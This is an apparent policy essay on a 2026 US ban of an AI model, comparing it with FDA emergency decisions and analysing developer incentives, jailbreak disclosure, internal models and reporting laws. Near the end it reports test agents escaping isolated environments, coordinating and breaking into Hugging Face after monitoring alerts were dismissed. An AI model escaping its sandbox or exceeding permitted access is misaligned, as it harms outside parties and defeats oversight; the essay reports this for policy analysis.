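By April 21 the count had risen to 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, and three of the women had died. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, put the rate at 7.0 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 for older women. Part of the increase came from widening the definition to include clots elsewhere in the body, which three of the 15 women had. Publicity may also have led doctors to recognise and report more cases.

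The committee weighed these risks against the vaccine's benefits. For every million doses given to women under 50, the CDC expected seven clotting cases and estimated that the vaccine would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid over a month. For women 50 and over, it expected one clotting case and estimated that the vaccine would prevent 394 deaths. If vaccination resumed for all adults at half its earlier rate, the CDC's model predicted 26 clotting cases and 586 to 1,435 fewer deaths over six months.

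On April 23 the committee voted 10 to 4 to keep recommending the vaccine for all adults. The four dissenters wanted a stronger warning for women under 50. They had a good point, because the per-dose estimates compared this vaccine with no vaccine, while many younger women could have had Pfizer or Moderna instead. Neither of those had any reported cases of the brain clot combined with low platelets. But health departments were using the single-dose vaccine for people who were hard to reach twice, such as those who were homeless or housebound.

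The FDA and the CDC lifted the pause that evening and added a warning to the fact sheets for doctors and patients. The FDA had never revoked the authorization, and the pause had only been a recommendation. The review continued, and *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) gives a further revision of the committee's advice, dated December 2021.

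### What the pause did to trust

MacNeil and colleagues also collected the surveys that the committee saw before it voted.

| Finding | What the survey compared | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 37% thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe, a drop of 15 points | Opinion just after the announcement and two to three days earlier | Few other events could explain the drop, but it may capture only the first shock |
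| Willingness to take it fell from 49% to 19% | Before the pause and April 19 | The pause was still in force, so people had not heard the committee's verdict |
| 40% were more likely to get a Covid vaccine and 36% had not changed their minds | People's own views now and a month earlier | Most of that month came before the pause |
| About half of unvaccinated people were less likely to get any Covid vaccine | People's own account of their views since the pause | Covers only people who had not yet been vaccinated |

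Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine clearly fell. But after April 13, a 35-year-old woman who could easily get another vaccine had good reason to avoid this one, even if she still trusted the FDA. The fall therefore combines a sensible reaction to new information with any loss of trust in the FDA.

The last two surveys conflict on whether the damage spread to other vaccines. This may be partly because people still unvaccinated in late April were already more hesitant. General enthusiasm for vaccination could also have been rising for other reasons, which would hide any harm from the pause in a month-long comparison.

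None of the four comparisons had a control group like the French and Spanish programmers in the research on Italy's ChatGPT block. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines could have served as one, because the pause did not apply to them. On April 19, between 56% and 68% of people were willing to take those vaccines, but without matching figures from before April 13 it is impossible to tell whether the pause had reduced confidence in them too. The surveys also recorded whether people said they would get vaccinated, which often differs from whether they do.

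### Political pressure

BioCentury reports that the hydroxychloroquine authorization led to accusations that the FDA had given in to the president. Rick Bright, who then headed the federal agency that develops drugs for emergencies, had formally requested the authorization. He later objected that some of the imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA said it had tested the imported drugs and that they met its standards. Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reports that Bright was seeking to return to his post after a transfer to another agency.

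Politics influenced how people used the antibody tests after the FDA had allowed them onto the market. Shuren and Stenzel wrote that government officials were "touting the potential usefulness of these tests for reopening the economy", in a passage quoted by MedTech Dive. The administration also made insurers cover the tests at no cost to patients, including, by their account, for uses that science did not support. As FDA officials with an interest in sharing the blame, they partly blamed this for the flood of poor tests, but they accepted that the FDA's own policy had allowed it.

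All this is good evidence that political pressure exposed the FDA to suspicion and encouraged misuse of the tests, but weak evidence about public confidence, because a critic's accusation does not show how many patients or doctors came to trust the agency less. People could use the published letters to judge the suspicion for themselves. They could see in March that the evidence for hydroxychloroquine was thin, and in June that the FDA had revoked the authorization after a large trial found no benefit.

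### How far the comparison with AI goes

Section 564 lets the FDA authorize drugs that would otherwise be illegal to sell, whereas Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5, a model already legally on sale. If the FDA revokes an authorization, the manufacturer can still seek ordinary approval, which has known requirements. When Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic returned to a market with no approval system. An exact copy of section 564 for AI would therefore first need a general ban on unapproved models.

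The vaccine pause is a closer match, because it also interrupted a product already in use, briefly and on early evidence. But on the first day the agencies published the number of cases and doses, the ages of the women affected and the date of the next meeting, whereas the letter Anthropic received contained no details of the danger. The pause was also only a recommendation, although doctors had little reason to ignore it.

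Several features of the medical system could work for AI models. Officials can publish criteria before they need them and use the same criteria to decide whether to withdraw a product. They can also use milder measures than withdrawal, such as the new warning on the vaccine, and let existing users finish what they have started. Given the antibody-test developers' complaints, officials could also judge an application by the rules in force when the developer submitted it.

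Data on continuing use could be easier to collect for a hosted model than for a drug. The FDA depended on busy doctors to report what happened to their patients, and few did. A developer's servers handle every request, so the developer can keep the records itself, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But the developer has an interest in how others read those records, so regulators would need their own access. Customers would reasonably object to officials reading their conversations.

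The medical standard of proof is much harder to copy for AI models. The RECOVERY trial could settle the main question about hydroxychloroquine because researchers assigned patients at random and counted deaths after 28 days. Researchers can't run a comparable trial in which they randomly give attackers a jailbreak and count the break-ins. Laboratory tests can measure whether a model helps with a sample attack, but the harm outside the laboratory depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

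Announcing the clots helped doctors treat them without making the vaccine more dangerous, whereas attackers can learn a working jailbreak once it is published. A vaccine also stays the same while officials study it, but a developer can replace a filter within weeks. Fixes are therefore quicker, but the earlier test results no longer describe the product on sale.

The FDA had experience that AI testers lack. It had issued 17 emergency authorizations for tests in the 2009 flu pandemic and more for later outbreaks, but it still misjudged the antibody tests and struggled with the number of applications. The government's testing agreements with AI developers were less than two years old when the June ban began. The NSA has far longer experience with cyberattacks, so the government is better prepared to judge a model's hacking skills than most other dangers the model poses.

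The CDC could also consult an established group of outside experts. Its vaccine committee had held 13 public meetings on Covid vaccines since June 2020, and a separate group of independent safety specialists met twice during the pause. Commerce would have to recruit such a group before the next emergency, because ten days is too short to find qualified people, check them for conflicts of interest and show them classified evidence.

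## How reversible bans change what developers do

A developer decides how much to spend on safeguards before it knows whether officials will object to its AI model. The prospect of a ban should raise that spending. The size of the increase depends on how much a ban would cost the developer and how much the chance of a ban would fall with better safeguards.

### The arithmetic of a ban

Suppose a developer gains v a week from a released AI model, and a ban would last D weeks. The chance of a ban is p0 without extra safeguards and p1 with them. On average the developer then loses p0 × v × D without the safeguards and p1 × v × D with them. Safeguards that cost c pay for themselves, on this ground alone, when:

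(p0 − p1) × v × D > c

The table shows two cases with illustrative numbers. It uses $100 million for v and 2.6 weeks for D, which is about the length of the June ban.

| | Safeguards matter a lot | Safeguards hardly matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban without extra safeguards (p0) | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a ban with them (p1) | 10% | 28% |
| Average loss without them | $78 million | $78 million |
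| Average loss with them | $26 million | $72.8 million |
| What the safeguards are worth | $52 million | $5.2 million |

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, so a gain of $100 million a week is modest for a leading model.

In both cases a ban costs $260 million and the developer starts with a 30% risk. But in the second case officials ban well-protected models almost as often as poorly protected ones, so the developer has little reason to pay for protection. It would turn down a $20 million improvement that it would buy in the first case. Longer bans are a poor remedy, because in the second case a ban would have to last 26 weeks before the safeguards were worth $52 million, and customers would lose the product for all that time.

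Developers have other reasons to build safeguards, such as preventing harm, avoiding lawsuits and reassuring customers. Safeguards also have drawbacks beyond the engineering time they require. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists problems with Fable's data retention among the reasons the company's growth slowed.

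### Did safeguards lower the risk in 2026?

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards, but it still had to withdraw the model after three days.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one with its tools above $14,000. It found universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each, including one for Grok's cyber safeguards for $24. The government had restricted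 the two best-protected models, one by order and one by request, and nobody has reported similar action against the other two.

This comparison is less damning than it looks, because officials worry most about the models that are best at hacking, and a weak filter matters less on a less capable model. The results also probably describe Fable 5 after Anthropic had strengthened it. Still, a developer could reasonably conclude that greater capability raises the risk of a ban more clearly than better safeguards lower it.

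Safeguards had a more visible effect on the length of the June ban, which ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier. That gives developers a reason to repair a model quickly once officials object, but not necessarily to spend more on safeguards beforehand. A company confident it can build a fix in two weeks may wait to see whether it needs one.

### Reporting a danger

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model must also consider whether reporting it would make a ban more likely. Suppose officials ban a model 20% of the time when the developer reports the flaw, and 60% of the time when they learn of it from someone else. If outsiders have a one-in-four chance of finding the flaw, a developer that keeps quiet faces a 15% risk of a ban, which is lower than the risk from reporting. Reporting could become the better choice if officials were more lenient with developers that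 report flaws, or if outsiders were more likely to find them.

Developers already had reasons to keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that a written record of a danger can later help people who sue, and that developers like to boast about how well their models resist attack. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

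After the June ban, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other developers. The company's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks still forbids participants to discuss flaws without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. If they are right, the ban improved reporting only for cyber jailbreaks, the kind of danger that led to it.

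Others expected the ban to discourage cooperation. An anonymous legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) asked why developers would work with the government if they believed inaccurate tests could lead to such drastic action. Cooperation has since grown, at least in public. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, and OpenAI waited for officials to finish testing GPT-5.6.

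Developers also kept disclosing embarrassing incidents. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes OpenAI's announcement in July that models in a test environment had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and cites a similar admission by Meta in August. But in both cases, another company was affected and could have disclosed the incident itself. It is much harder to know whether developers now keep quiet about flaws that only they have found.

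### Rivals and officials

A company can make a ban on a rival's model more likely, at little risk to itself, by reporting a flaw in it. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 raised the suspicion that it was trying to hurt a competitor, because Amazon sells competing models, but its motive remains conjecture. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, who said that Amazon would in many cases see Anthropic as "the enemy". The same article also attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic, so Amazon had a lot to lose too.

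Reports from rivals can be useful because few outsiders are as good at finding flaws. But a rival may report only its competitors' flaws, or exaggerate them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping Anthropic draft its severity scale for jailbreaks, which officials could use to check how serious a reported flaw is.

If a million dollars spent on lobbying lowers the chance of a ban more than a million spent on filters, a developer that cares only about avoiding a ban will spend the money on lobbying. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their resources "competing for political favors". Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, sees a pattern in which the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. If so, developers could protect themselves by complying with the administration's requests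 in general, not only by improving their safeguards.

There is little direct evidence so far that developers have moved money from safeguards to lobbying. Anthropic has appointed its first chief global affairs officer, but a company of its size would probably have created such a post anyway.

### Choosing when to release

The public starts looking for jailbreaks as soon as a model is available, so the risk of a ban is probably highest in the first days. A developer can reduce its exposure by releasing the model to a few customers first, which puts less revenue at risk and leaves fewer people looking for flaws. It can also postpone the launch or keep the model for its own staff.

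FAR.AI mentions an unnamed leading developer that delayed a launch until it had stronger biological and cyber safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to attack GPT-5.6 before the preview and planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. Both cases fit the prediction that developers would become more careful, but a responsible developer might have taken the same steps for such capable models without a ban.

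### Why developers may expect a ban to end early

Officials may have good reason to lift a ban early even if they meant to keep it when they imposed it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates it with a government that does not want houses built on a flood plain and says it will not pay for flood defences there. People who expect the government to relent once the houses exist will build them anyway, and the government will then find it best to protect them.

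An AI developer can reason in the same way. Officials may threaten to keep a model offline until its safeguards are excellent. Once the ban begins, customers complain and network defenders lose a tool, so a partial fix starts to seem good enough to officials. A developer that foresees this will use a smaller D. Four days into the June ban, Linthicum predicted that the two sides would reconcile within 48 hours. If developers expected bans to last only two days, the safeguards worth $52 million in the first column of the table would be worth about $5.7 million.

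The ban lasted longer than Linthicum predicted but ended sooner than some others expected. On June 18, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gave July 22 as the median date for Fable 5's return, three weeks later than the actual date. Developers may therefore expect the next ban to be shorter. But the June case is only a partial example of time inconsistency, and a weaker one than the 2018 ZTE settlement, because by one official's account the government rejected Anthropic's first fixes and held out for more.

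The same problem can weaken a promise not to ban a model. Officials might promise that a model that passes review can stay on the market, to encourage developers to submit models. If someone finds a jailbreak after launch, officials may think it safer to break the promise than to keep it. American and British officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. A developer that remembers this will expect less protection from a review and have less reason to volunteer for one.

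### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why a company may delay even a profitable investment. Waiting has value if the company cannot recover the money once it is spent and will soon learn more about whether the investment is worthwhile.

Suppose safeguards cost $20 million, and the developer thinks it equally likely that officials will care about them a lot or hardly at all. Using the table's figures, the safeguards are worth $52 million in the first case and $5.2 million in the second, an average of $28.6 million. If the developer buys them now, it gains $8.6 million on average. If it can wait until it knows how much officials care, it will buy them only if officials care a lot, and gain $16 million on average. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $7.4 million, for example because officials ban the model in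 the meantime. Uncertainty about what officials want can therefore delay spending on safeguards that are worth more on average than they cost.

Research on other industries supports the idea that companies invest less when policy is uncertain. *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook, 2012) compared companies in 48 countries and found that they invested an average of 4.8% less in years with national elections. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion, 2016) found that investment falls when newspapers report more uncertainty about policy. The fall was larger for companies whose investments are hard to reverse and for those that depend more on government spending.

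A power that officials rarely use can still change what companies do. The closest parallel to a reversible ban may be the American threat to raise tariffs on China. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States had to renew China's normal tariff rates every year. It always renewed them, but *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, 2017) estimates that reducing the threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005.

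AI developers have not visibly held back their largest investments. In the filing that Nolan describes, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company that waits falls behind rivals that keep building, and computing power remains useful even if officials ban one model. Uncertainty is more likely to delay safeguards designed to satisfy a particular official, because those are harder to adapt.

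### What changed after June

Most of the documented changes happened at Anthropic. The evidence that the ban changed other developers' behaviour is much thinner.

| Area | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported bypass | Other developers strengthened theirs because they feared a ban |
| Jailbreak reports | Anthropic opened a cyber channel and announced a round-the-clock team to monitor reports | Developers now hide more of the flaws they find themselves |
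| Government testing | Anthropic promised officials earlier access and computing power for tests | It would have refused without the ban |
| Release practice | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Developers staged their autumn launches because of the June ban |
| Public statements | Anthropic asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers | It softened its criticism to protect future releases |

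The classifier is the clearest effect of the ban. It is less clear that the ban led to the promises on testing, because they extended earlier cooperation and Trump's executive order already encouraged access for testing.

### Investors

Investors had good reason to worry in June, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Its median forecast of Anthropic's market value barely changed, but the low end of its range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After Commerce lifted the controls, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. These are one company's forecasts, not market prices, but they suggest that the ban mainly made a very bad outcome more likely.

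Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government might impose similar restrictions again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also told investors that its position on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). A company selling shares has to disclose such risks, so the warnings show that Anthropic considered another ban possible, but not how likely it thought one was.

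Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the risk of another ban. The company sold them in November at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81 billion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round in May (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). Investors might have paid more without that risk, but it was clearly small compared with the growth they expected.

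The company's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. This slowdown is hard to attribute to the ban, because the whole ban fell in the second quarter and Fable 5 returned on the first day of the third. Mowshowitz points to stronger competition, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models. Some customers may have turned away after June because they feared another shutdown, but the revenue figures do not show how much this contributed to the slowdown.

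The evidence about OpenAI is weaker still. In late June, OpenAI was considering delaying its own share offering, and Semafor mentioned this alongside the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, "perhaps coincidentally". But executives were reportedly worried about the volatile debut of SpaceX's shares and an unsettled stock market.

### Customers make contingency plans

The June ban disrupted few large customers. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, explains that most businesses had not had time to build Fable 5 into their products. A ban on a model that had been on sale for a year could do much more damage.

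Forrester advises businesses to build software that can switch between models, test a substitute before they need it, and list every process that depends on one particular model. It also advises them to ask suppliers which models their products use, since a business can lose a tool when its supplier loses a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds that companies should check which foreign employees and contractors have access, and record when they suspended a model and what replaced it. This advice does not show how many customers have followed it.

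If many customers have a tested substitute, a ban could cost the model's developer more revenue, because those customers can leave within hours and may not return. They also suffer less from the ban and complain less, so officials can keep it in place for longer. Contingency plans could therefore make the threat of a long ban more believable.

### Europe and the Chinese alternative

European politicians reacted within hours. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis records calls for technological independence from across French politics. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, complained of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the ban showed why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty.

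Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, does not think Washington was targeting Europe, since officials reportedly wanted the models offline for everyone. He thinks the order singled out foreigners because export law was the strongest tool immediately available, and he warns that European defenders would only weaken themselves by giving up the best models. But a European hospital loses access whatever the motive, so his argument does little to reduce the case for an alternative.

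Most countries cannot build a frontier model of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that about 90% of the relevant computing power is in two countries. It recommends cheaper steps, such as negotiating guarantees of access, cooperating regionally, and running models on domestic computers. Open-weight models suit this last option because foreign officials cannot switch off a copy that a country already has.

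In July the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks. On a simulated company network it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models and see a smaller difference. Kimi K3 is therefore a usable fallback for security work, but not yet an equal replacement. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that relying on open models carries more political risk than people commonly assume.

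Nobody knows how many customers have moved to Chinese models because of the ban. Linthicum said foreign customers might drift away, and CEPA writes that Chinese competitors are gaining ground, but neither gives figures. Chinese models were also improving, which would attract customers even without a ban. Forrester advises American businesses against switching outright, because a Chinese supplier brings its own export-control risks and a more direct risk of state access to data, but recommends considering foreign suppliers as a backup.

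### The case for an occasional surprise

Some uncertainty about what triggers a ban may help by making developers leave a wider margin. A developer that knows the exact limit can build a model that falls just short of it, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. A single dramatic ban could also persuade executives to take safeguards seriously when years of warnings had not, with only 18 days lost.

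Anthropic's quick response supports this view. Within three weeks it had a new classifier, a draft severity scale and a plan for outsiders to report jailbreaks. It then raised a record sum in its share sale, so the ban evidently did not cripple the company. Developers' complaints that sudden bans make their business impossible deserve some scepticism.

Surprise inspections work best when people know the rule but not when they will be inspected. A taxpayer who might be audited at any time has a reason to file an honest return, because honesty greatly reduces the chance of a penalty. If the tax office punished honest and dishonest people almost equally often, random audits would mostly give people a reason to seek the inspectors' favor. Officials who test AI models could likewise publish the rule and keep the tests secret.

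FAR.AI's July results also give little sign that the June ban made careless developers more careful. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment, most of it before the ban. Six weeks after Fable 5 went offline, two of the four models were still easy to break, although FAR.AI says defences already existed for every weakness it found. But six weeks is a short time to judge by, and the developers of those two models may have thought officials cared only about the most capable models.

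## Whether release bans push development out of sight

Officials could take Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because Anthropic had released it. If developers risk a ban by releasing a model, but not by training it or using it internally, they have a reason to delay releasing their strongest models. The public and the government could then know less about the most dangerous models, even though such bans are meant to protect the public.

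Lost sales alone give developers only a weak reason to delay a release. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a 30% chance of a ban lasting 2.6 weeks costs a developer about 0.8 of a week's revenue on average. Waiting also costs revenue, so even a delay that removed the risk completely would save money only if it lasted less than six days.

The June order created a stronger reason, because it also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, says that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. By that estimate, much of a developer's research staff could lose access to a model once it is released. But the letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Under the Radar* cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. If so, Anthropic's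 foreign staff could have lost access to the named models but still used a better one.

Developers can keep a model out of sight by delaying its release, using it internally without disclosing it, offering it only to chosen partners, or moving its development abroad.

### Delayed release

Developers held models back long before any government banned one. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and refinement before it released GPT-4 in 2023. It announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, points out that in 2025 OpenAI also had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition but that it would not release for months. Some of this delay is ordinary engineering, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run.

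Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence that safety concerns can also lead a developer to keep a model internal. Anthropic's staff had access to it for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then withheld it from the public because of its capabilities, two months before the first ban. Attributing a later delay to fear of a ban therefore requires evidence that the developer would not have waited anyway.

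GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government-caused delay. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described the model on June 29 as waiting for government approval. But OpenAI had announced it and published test results when the limited preview began, so outsiders already knew a good deal about the model while they waited for access.

The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now give their strongest models to selected partners first. But it offers no measurement from after the June ban, and the known delays show no clear trend. A two-month lead may still matter more than it used to, because models now improve more in that time.

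### Use inside the company

Developers may keep a model internal even when they don't fear a ban. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, reports interviews about whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who clearly answered, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected public release.

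The participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave commercial reasons for keeping a model internal. A company that alone has the model can use it to speed up its own research, while a public release lets rivals distil it. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Others thought that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting would make models harder to keep secret.

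The commercial reasons get stronger as models become more useful to their developers. According to Anthropic figures cited by the America First Policy Institute, the company's output of production code per employee in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the pre-2025 average, with AI writing more than 80% of the code. A company in that position would keep using its newest models internally under almost any release policy. A ban has a marginal effect if it leads the company to say less about those models or release them later.

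A company can also avoid release altogether. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the government therefore has no view into its work. The company adopted this approach well before June 2026, so the ban cannot explain it. But a control that starts at release would not have covered any of the company's work so far.

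### Release to chosen partners

When a developer offers a model only to selected partners, the public usually knows the model exists, but independent researchers cannot test it. This practice also has a good security justification. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between a defender and an attacker, using estimates from a panel of language models. When only the defender gets the newest model, the simulated frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26, because the defender can start repairing systems while the attacker still has the previous generation. The numbers depend heavily on the panel's estimates, but the reasoning matches what Anthropic said about Project Glasswing in April.

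Government pressure has narrowed access to a model at least once. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but instead began with about 20 customers. Officials had asked for the limits, and OpenAI did not hide the model from them, but almost everyone else was unable to examine it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that government agencies now assess models and designate trusted partners through internal processes. As a result, independent researchers cannot tell how to qualify for early access.

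### Moving abroad

No American frontier developer is known to have moved its work abroad because of the June order. Moving would be expensive and might not help, because US export law can apply to American technology in other countries. A company that wants to avoid a release ban can more easily stay where it is and release nothing.

Customers can switch to foreign models much more easily than developers can relocate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, capable reasoning models became available outside any American laboratory's release process. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026, and published its weights 11 days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, so many people who can download it cannot run it themselves.

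If an American ban sends customers to foreign models with published weights, the US government loses control over what they use, but researchers can examine those models more closely than any hosted American model. They may still know little about how the models were trained or what the developers have not released.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an unreleased model caused harm outside the company that built it. OpenAI was testing how well several models, running with weaker safeguards than its public products, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents, copies of a model that act on their own, were supposed to stay in isolated test environments. They found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

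According to an outside investigation cited by Perez, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to pass their test, not to harm Hugging Face. Some kept attacking because they wrongly believed the test required more than the answer they already had.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. An alert from OpenAI's own monitoring led to the discovery on July 19. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its responsibility on July 21.

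OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI cleaned up the affected system after an outage in early July and resumed testing. It published its full account on August 26.

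OpenAI also changed its description of the model. In July it attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it said the main cause was an internal research model it had never intended to release. A review that begins when a company plans a release would not have covered that model. Officials were still testing GPT-5.6 when the June 27 alert came, and even from a perfect test of GPT-5.6 they would have learned little about the internal model.

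The incident is strong evidence that internal models can be dangerous, but not that bans lead companies to keep models internal. OpenAI began training this group of research models in May and June, and nothing in its account suggests that it kept them internal for fear of a ban. The incident does show how much outsiders depend on luck to learn about such models. They learned about this one because it attacked another company, which then disclosed the attack. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI could have decided whether to tell anyone.

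### What a federal review reveals, and to whom

Supporters of pre-release review can argue that it makes development more visible to officials. Without a review, officials might first see a dangerous model on launch day. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 gives them up to 30 days with a model before release, so they learn things they would otherwise miss, at least about models that developers want to release.

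The secret framework may also restrict internal use, because it reportedly limits employees' access during those 30 days. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) takes this to mean that a company's own staff would lose some or all access to the model while officials test it. If that reading is right, the rule would protect against misuse by insiders, but it would also give a developer that relies on the model for research a reason to submit it as late as possible.

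The America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether officials can test a model during development or only discuss it. It worries that a company could avoid review by altering a model slightly or by saying it does not intend to release that version. It suggests requiring a company to tell the government as soon as any model matches or exceeds the company's previous best on the government's classified tests. That rule would have been more likely to catch the model in the Hugging Face incident.

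Almost nobody outside the government and the participating companies sees the results of a review. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the tests. Axios reported that American allies are also guessing about the reviews. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the programme. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described criticism that the agencies had revealed very little about how they test models.

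Officials may now know more about unreleased models than they did before June, but the public does not. That is an improvement if officials use the information well, which outsiders cannot check. A private warning to the NSA also does not help a hospital or a software company prepare for a new kind of attack.

### Duties to report internal use

Some laws already require developers to tell governments about internal models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a broader federal duty. The table compares the proposal with the main existing laws.

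| Law or proposal | What developers must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A state office |
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed or will pass a threshold of training computation, within two weeks | The European Commission |
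| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | How far AI has automated their research, every quarter, and major changes within four business days | Federal regulators, with a public summary of the safety information |

California's law comes closest to covering hidden models, but developers write the risk assessments themselves and may choose a different reporting schedule. They must publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face incident met those conditions.

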